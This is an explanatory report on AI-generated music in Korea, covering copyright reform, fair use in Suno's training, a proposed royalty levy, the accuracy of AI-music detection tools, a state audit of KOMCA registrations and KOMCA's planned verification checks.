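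The committee adopted the action plan on 25 February 2026. Herald Business reports that the government would support the trade in music licences and give owners of works without a market, such as public posts, a way to opt out. The government also promised to prepare changes to laws including the Copyright Act. The wording of those changes will matter because a song on YouTube is both data on the web and a work with a market.

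The government aimed to revise the Copyright Act by the second quarter of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*. It seems to have missed that target, since the exemption was still hypothetical in the record companies' September survey. A separate June bill would state that AI developers may use training data that isn't personal information. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes the bill's purpose as filling a gap left by privacy law, so it may not affect copyright.

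Until the law changes, Korean courts would have to decide whether fair use covers Suno's training. Korea's Copyright Act lists four fair-use factors much like the American ones. In February the culture ministry published a guide to applying them to AI, though ZDNet Korea notes that it does not bind judges. Under the guide, the case for fair use is stronger when training gives a model general abilities without reproducing particular works, and when the system refuses requests to copy them. Suno could point out that it blocks prompts asking for a known artist or song.

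The fourth factor, harm to the market, may be harder for Suno to overcome. The owner's better argument seems to be the lost licence fee. Music companies already sell training licences, so an owner whose work Suno took for free can argue that it lost a sale. The owner could also argue that Suno's songs compete with human ones, with Meomuru's No. 1 as a striking example. But new songs always compete with old ones, and a court may not count competition from a song that copies none of them.

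### Whether the song's makers should pay

Lee Si-ha's personal idea, a levy of perhaps 10% on the royalties of AI-assisted songs, would raise very little for existing writers. The song, the biggest AI-assisted hit Korea has had, has earned an estimated 200 million won. If that estimate is right and all of it is the record producer's share of streaming income, the authors' share would be about 43.5 million won, assuming KOMCA collected it in full. A 10% levy on that would raise 4.35 million won, or 67 won for each of KOMCA's 65,000 members, which is the revenue from about ten streams.

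Lee and Choi benefited from the training. Without it they would have had to compose the whole tune and hire a singer and a band, so it isn't absurd to ask them to pay the musicians something. But they had no say in the training and no practical way of finding out whose music Suno had used. Suno chose the recordings, copied them and sells the result to more than two million subscribers, and the Munich court held it responsible even for output that someone else had prompted.

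A levy on royalties would also miss most of the people who benefit. Someone who uploads a thousand one-click songs would pay nothing, because KOMCA would not register the songs, and a songwriter who hides the use of AI would pay nothing either. The money would come from people who did enough of the work to earn royalties and disclosed their use of AI. It would not reach everyone whose work Suno used, since KOMCA represents songwriters and publishers, and the training data also included the work of singers, instrumentalists and record companies.

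Charging Suno avoids most of these problems. If it paid KOMCA for a licence, it could spread the cost over its subscriptions, and Lee and Choi would contribute along with every other user, including the makers of one-click songs. But under Suno's current terms, rights holders may be entitled to collect revenue when people distribute its output on other platforms, so users could one day be charged more directly, through a deduction from a song's income on Melon. Those terms took effect in September, after Meomuru's hit came out.

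The levy's one real advantage is that KOMCA could introduce it without Suno's agreement, though KOMCA would probably need its members' votes and the culture ministry's approval. If KOMCA wants the levy as a stopgap, it could charge only for songs made with models it has not licensed. Songwriters would then have a reason to choose a licensed service, and Suno would have another reason to sign a licensing deal. The levy would end once Suno paid, so nobody would pay twice for the same training.

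## Whether anyone can measure AI's share of a song

KOMCA's planned 50% threshold for disclosure and the 51% threshold in its August rules can only be applied if someone can work out how much AI did. Detection tools are good at recognizing tracks that came straight from a generator, but they analyse sound, and a songwriter's share depends on who wrote the words and notes.

### The traces that generators leave

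Most music generators first produce a compressed description of a song, then expand it into an audio file through layers that each increase the number of values per second. This expansion leaves small peaks of energy at regular frequency intervals. For example, a layer that turns 6,000 values per second into 48,000 leaves a peak every 6,000 hertz from 0 to 24,000.

When a generator stacks several layers, their peaks combine into a more complex pattern. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) states that this pattern depends only on the network's design, not on its training music. A ballad and a techno track from the same model should therefore have the same pattern, and a microphone recording of a band should have none. The music usually masks the peaks, but software can find them.

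Korean detection firms train their tools on hundreds of thousands of songs from services such as Suno to recognize the traces each service leaves. Six Korean music rights organizations jointly assessed the firms and found that they all worked this way, 고 reports. KOMCA's chairman, Lee Si-ha, described the technology as sheer drudgery and said the best firm is the one that updates its tool most diligently. Suno replaced all its models in September 2026, so a tool last updated before then may not recognize Suno's current songs.

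### Why a score is not a share

Even a perfect tool for detecting AI-generated audio would get the authorship of some songs wrong. It would find no trace of a generator in a band's recording of a song written entirely by Suno, but it would find that trace throughout Suno's performance of a song that a person wrote at the piano.

Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk's habit of feeding reworked music back into Suno makes AI's share even harder to measure. Suno presumably generates new audio each time, so a melody they had completely rewritten would carry as strong a trace of AI as one they had left alone.

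Many tools report how likely a track is to involve AI, so a score of 70% does not mean that AI made 70% of the song. Lee Si-ha told Korea JoongAng Daily that a Suno track still scores 50 to 70% after someone has changed its key and recorded new vocals over it. In his view, the score drops substantially only when people have done the overwhelming majority of the creative work.

고 describes a similar test with a different result. Lee Si-ha moved a Suno song into Cubase, changed its key and added a keyboard part. The two Korean tools that the rights organizations had chosen still detected AI, but estimated its use at 30 to 40%. If KOMCA treated that number as AI's share of the composition, the song would fall below the planned 50% line, and its writer would not have to declare anything despite having changed very little.

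These tests suggest that the tools can spot lightly edited Suno songs. They don't show how often the tools wrongly flag human-made songs, because Lee Si-ha did not describe testing any. He accepts that the tools reliably catch only one-click songs and that none can distinguish a 51% contribution from a 49% one.

Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI's share directly in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, using 240 professionally produced songs with each instrument on its own track. To imitate AI-generated parts, they passed some of the instruments through a neural codec, a program that compresses and rebuilds sound and leaves traces like a generator's. They mixed these with the untouched instruments in 21,212 combinations, so they knew what share of each mix had been processed.

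That share was a share of sound energy, which grows with the square of a sound wave's height. If an AI voice and a human guitar, bass and drum kit all have waves of the same height, AI's share is one quarter. An engineer can then push the song past the 50% line without anyone writing or singing anything new, because doubling the height of the voice's waves quadruples its energy and raises AI's share to four sevenths, or 57%.

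An ordinary detector that was over 99% accurate on wholly AI or wholly human tracks did badly on tracks that combined the two. When AI supplied 40 to 50% of the energy, the detector's median score was 10%. Overall, guessing the average share for every song was a more accurate way to estimate AI's share than using the detector's scores.

A model that the researchers trained for the task did much better, with an average error of 7.6 percentage points, but that is still too large to distinguish 51% from 49%. They didn't test it on Suno's output or on songs with normal studio processing, so the error on a real release could be much larger.

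### How often the tools are right

Deezer has published much of the research on detection. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), its researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin found that even basic models easily exceeded 99% accuracy in controlled tests. They presented this partly as a warning, because a tool that does well in the laboratory can still fail on music unlike its training examples.

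In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They collected 361,166 tracks, including music from ten AI generators, and compared eleven detectors. They also used 8,672 human songs from a different archive to test the detectors they had trained. All of these songs went online before 2010, so modern AI could not have made them.

The table shows four of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of AI tracks and the percentage of human tracks that a detector identifies correctly.

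| Detector | Balanced accuracy on familiar kinds of music | Unfamiliar human songs wrongly flagged | AI tracks missed after a change of pitch or tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | At least 99.5% | More than 40% | 11% |
| AST | At least 99.5% | 20% | 4% |
| M5 | 94% | 24% | 26% |
| Deezer's published method | 98% | 6% | 94% |

ResNet18+Spec was almost perfect on familiar music but wrongly flagged more than two in five of the older human songs. The 99.5% figure is therefore irrelevant to a songwriter accused by such a tool. Deezer's method wrongly flagged far fewer human songs, but it missed nearly all AI tracks after their pitch or tempo was changed. It looks for peaks at particular frequencies, and changing the pitch moves them.

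Commercial tools were not necessarily better. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged only about 2% of human ones. Resemble AI, from a company better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 71% of human tracks. Liu and colleagues did not test the two Korean tools that KOMCA plans to use.

Results also vary with the type of human music. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tested a public research version of Deezer's method, not the tool Deezer uses on its own service. The method wrongly flagged 2% of human songs from one archive as AI, but 21% of a few dozen difficult examples from the web. It caught 97% of the Suno tracks, but only 33% of tracks from a mixed collection of other generators.

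Two other detectors in Oh's test did worse than chance at ranking AI tracks above human ones. The best detector, ArtifactNet, caught 90% of Suno tracks but only 65% of Udio tracks. Oh also developed ArtifactNet, so someone else needs to confirm that it performs best.

Studies disagree about how well detectors work on generators that were not in their training data. In MUSEBENCH, several models often stayed above 95% balanced accuracy when Liu and colleagues left one generator out of the training. Han, Wang and Gui (2026) report in *MusicDET* that existing detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar generators. They trained their own detector only on human music, so it flags anything unusual and doesn't need examples from the next version of Suno. It outperformed conventional detectors on two collections, particularly on unfamiliar generators, but it may also flag unusual human music.

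KOMCA would also need clean copies of the songs. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 40 hours of real television recordings. The scores for AI and human music overlapped substantially, even for a detector the researchers had trained on broadcast sound. Scanning Korean broadcasts would therefore be a poor way to find undeclared AI.

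### Songs that are partly human

Deezer's researchers have also studied songs that combine human and AI recordings. For *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) took 150 songs with separate vocals and accompaniment, passed one or both parts through a neural codec to imitate AI generation, and mixed the parts at different volumes. A detector trained only on wholly human and wholly AI tracks often classified the half-human mixes as entirely AI-generated.

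| Volume of the AI part | AI vocals, human accompaniment: classed as fully AI | Human vocals, AI accompaniment: classed as fully AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 decibels quieter | 12% | 97% |
| Unchanged | 55% | 99% |
| 12 decibels louder | 89% | 100% |

The detector analyzes high frequencies, where drums usually dominate and voices are weaker. It therefore nearly always detected AI accompaniment, but whether it detected an AI voice depended heavily on the mix. Turning up the vocals could change the result from "human" to "AI".

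Separating the voice from the accompaniment and testing each part did not work. When a human sang over AI accompaniment, the detector classified the human voice as AI in 94.7% of cases, apparently because the separation software had spread traces of the accompaniment into the vocal.

Rigaud and colleagues then tested short pieces of the complete mix, using the separated parts only to estimate how loud the voice and accompaniment were at each moment. This greatly reduced the false alarms about human singers over AI accompaniment, to 26.2%, but the method would still misidentify about one such singer in four. The researchers warn that musicians need a way to appeal when a detector's mistake could cost them money.

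Chart rules like Australia's exclude songs with an AI lead vocal, but the voice is the harder part for these detectors to judge. A streaming chart with thousands of songs would mostly have to rely on what the makers declare.

Meomuru's November single has an AI lead voice and human musicians, like the mixes in the study. A detector might classify it as AI or human, depending on how loud the voice is and who or what played the drums. "The Adult I Dreamed Of" should be easier to recognize as AI, since both its voice and its instruments seem to come from Suno.

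But the study deliberately excluded generated recordings with human-written lyrics, such as the hit. Software can look for patterns typical of AI-written text, though Rigaud and colleagues describe its performance as limited. A high score for the hit would confirm what the duo have already disclosed about Suno, but it would not show who wrote the words.

### What the state audit found

The state auditor also relied on a detection tool when it judged that 5,200 of 8,540 songs (60.9%) probably involved AI, according to the Korean daily Asia Today (*보건의료 공공데이터 제공 17건 그쳐…음원 10곡 중 6곡 AI 작곡 가능성*). Reports of the audit don't identify the tool or give its error rate.

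The auditor began with 81 people who had each entrusted at least 200 songs to KOMCA in 2024, Star News Korea reports. It then chose the 29 who received royalties through streaming services and tested all the songs they registered that year.

The auditor picked such prolific writers that its rate is a poor guide to songwriters in general. If the 5,200 flagged songs were the only ones with AI among the roughly 131,000 that KOMCA registered in 2024, the rate for the year would be 4%. It could be far higher, because the audit did not test about 122,000 of those songs.

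Within the sample, the finding is fairly robust even if the program was poor. Suppose it caught 90% of AI songs but wrongly flagged 20% of human ones. It would then have flagged 60.9% of the sample if about 58% of the songs involved AI. If it wrongly flagged 40% of human songs, the true share would be about 42%. These error rates are assumptions, but even with the worse pair, about 3,600 songs would involve AI. The program could not show how much people had contributed to any of those songs.

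KOMCA replied the next day that no authoritative technology anywhere could accurately determine whether a song used AI, according to Sports World, the Segye Ilbo's sister paper. It said it therefore had to rely on writers' declarations, and it blamed this limitation for false ones. The association also said it was examining registration patterns, usage data and payment data, and had withheld royalties from suspicious songs it found in places such as YouTube Shorts.

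The reply is a fair objection to treating all 5,200 songs as proven cases, but a weaker defence of how KOMCA accepted them. According to Hankyung's business magazine, the auditor found that KOMCA had not told writers that its contracts excluded purely AI-generated works. KOMCA could have told them that, and asked whether they had used AI, without any detection technology.

KOMCA also said in March that it was speeding up work on a Korean detection program. At the November hearing, Lee Si-ha said the association had no plans to develop one. It now intends to use existing tools, but only as the first step in a longer check.

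### KOMCA's planned checks

Korea JoongAng Daily describes four steps for catching entirely AI-generated songs:

1. Two Korean detection firms screen the songs.
2. Overseas firms analyse them in more detail.
3. A panel of composers, sound engineers and other experts listens to the high-risk songs in batches of 100, for signs such as distortion in the high frequencies.
4. The people who registered the flagged songs submit project files from their music software, or other evidence of what they created.

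Anyone who cannot support their claim could face the threefold penalty, as well as civil and criminal action. This is much better than relying on a score, which only leads to further questions, but a writer who has done nothing wrong could still have to prove it.

The table shows how often that might happen at different false-alarm rates. In this example, KOMCA screens 10,000 songs, of which 1,000 are fully AI-generated and 9,000 are human-made, and the first tool catches 90% of the AI songs. All of these figures are assumptions, but the rates of 2%, 6% and 20% are close to results in the studies above.

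| Human songs wrongly flagged | AI songs flagged | Human songs flagged | Human share of all flagged songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| 2% | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 6% | 900 | 540 | 38% |
| 20% | 900 | 1,800 | 67% |

If one song in ten is AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of AI songs and wrongly flags 2% of human songs will be wrong about one in six of the songs it flags. If KOMCA used it to screen all of the roughly 200,000 songs it registers in a year, about 3,600 human songs would be wrongly flagged. The share of wrong flags rises when AI songs are rarer. If only 100 of 10,000 songs were AI-generated, the detector would flag 90 of those and 198 human songs, so more than two-thirds of the flagged songs would be human.

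A second tool helps only if its errors differ from the first tool's. If the errors were independent and the second tool had the same 2% error rate, it would also wrongly flag only about four of the 180 human songs. But the Korean firms all use the same approach, and an overseas firm may well use it too, so both tools could wrongly flag a human recording that happens to resemble AI output. If that happened with half of the 180 songs, 90 human songs would go on to the panel, along with at least as many AI songs as KOMCA's tools had agreed on.

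The panel adds human judgement, but nobody has published a test of its accuracy. Most people in the Deezer and Ipsos survey could not identify the AI songs. Experts should do better, but knowing that software has already flagged every song in the batch may bias them. KOMCA could measure their accuracy by secretly including in each batch ten songs that it knows humans made. If the panel judged three of those to be AI-made, its other verdicts would be hard to trust.

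Listening also takes time. At three and a half minutes a song, playing a batch of 100 once takes almost six hours. Even the 1,080 songs flagged in the 2% example would take the panel 63 hours if it had to hear them all. The overseas analysis should reduce the number that reach the panel, but KOMCA could hardly check its whole catalogue this way.

KOMCA's plan to check randomly selected songs every month is more realistic. Lee Si-ha compares it to drunk-driving enforcement, which deters people without catching everyone. If KOMCA checked 1,000 of the roughly 17,000 songs it registers each month, each song would have about a 6% chance of being checked. Someone who falsely registered ten songs would have about a 45% chance of having at least one checked, and someone who falsely registered 300 would be almost certain to. Random checks should therefore work well against mass registration but poorly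 against a songwriter who hides Suno's part in a single hit.

KOMCA also has to decide which recording to test. It manages rights to lyrics and compositions, but detection tools analyze audio. A songwriter could copy a Suno melody by ear, sell it to an idol group and register the group's new recording, which might carry no trace of AI. Another songwriter could write a song without AI but submit a demo with an AI voice, as some composers do. KOMCA's tools would be more likely to flag the second song, even though only the first was composed with AI.

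### What records of the creative process could show

Project files can contain information that detection tools cannot recover, such as the separate audio tracks, the edits and sometimes earlier versions of the melody. For "The Adult I Dreamed Of", project files and detection tools would provide different information.

| Question | Detection tool | The duo's records |
|---|---|---|
| Did a generator produce the sound? | Probably | Yes, if they kept Suno's output |
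| Which parts did it produce? | Only roughly | Yes, if the parts are on separate tracks |
| Who wrote the lyrics? | No | Dated drafts would support the duo's account |
| How much of Suno's melody did the duo change? | No | Yes, if they kept the first version |
| Did they sing their own melody into Suno? | No | Yes, if they kept the recordings |

Even complete records would not settle the percentage, because it depends on how the music is counted. In a hypothetical song, a 12-bar verse plays twice and an 8-bar chorus plays four times. Suno wrote the verse melody, and a person wrote the chorus melody. The person wrote 8 of the 20 different bars, or 40%, but the chorus fills 32 of the 56 bars that listeners hear, or 57%. Under a 51% rule, the person would get the composer's royalty by the second count but not by the first.

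Even with better software, KOMCA would have to choose how to measure AI's share of a song, and each method would produce odd results. Counting bars would give a memorable chorus the same weight as a forgettable verse of the same length. Judging the importance of each part would bring back the disagreements that a percentage was supposed to avoid. Paying separately for lyrics, melody and arrangement would reduce the problem, but not remove it when a person and Suno both contributed to the melody.

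Records can also mislead. A songwriter could enter a Suno melody into a new project note by note, make and correct a few deliberate mistakes, and create a convincing history of human work. Lyric drafts are even easier to fake, because copying a chatbot's verse into a notebook takes a minute. An honest writer who composed on a guitar and kept only the final recording might have much less evidence.

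KOMCA could address some of this by asking the writer to explain the changes in person, or to develop a similar melody while a composer from the panel watches. Records held by Suno would be stronger evidence than files on the writer's computer because they would be harder for the writer to alter. If Lee and Choi can still retrieve their first Suno drafts, with dates and prompts, those drafts would show the melody before they changed it.
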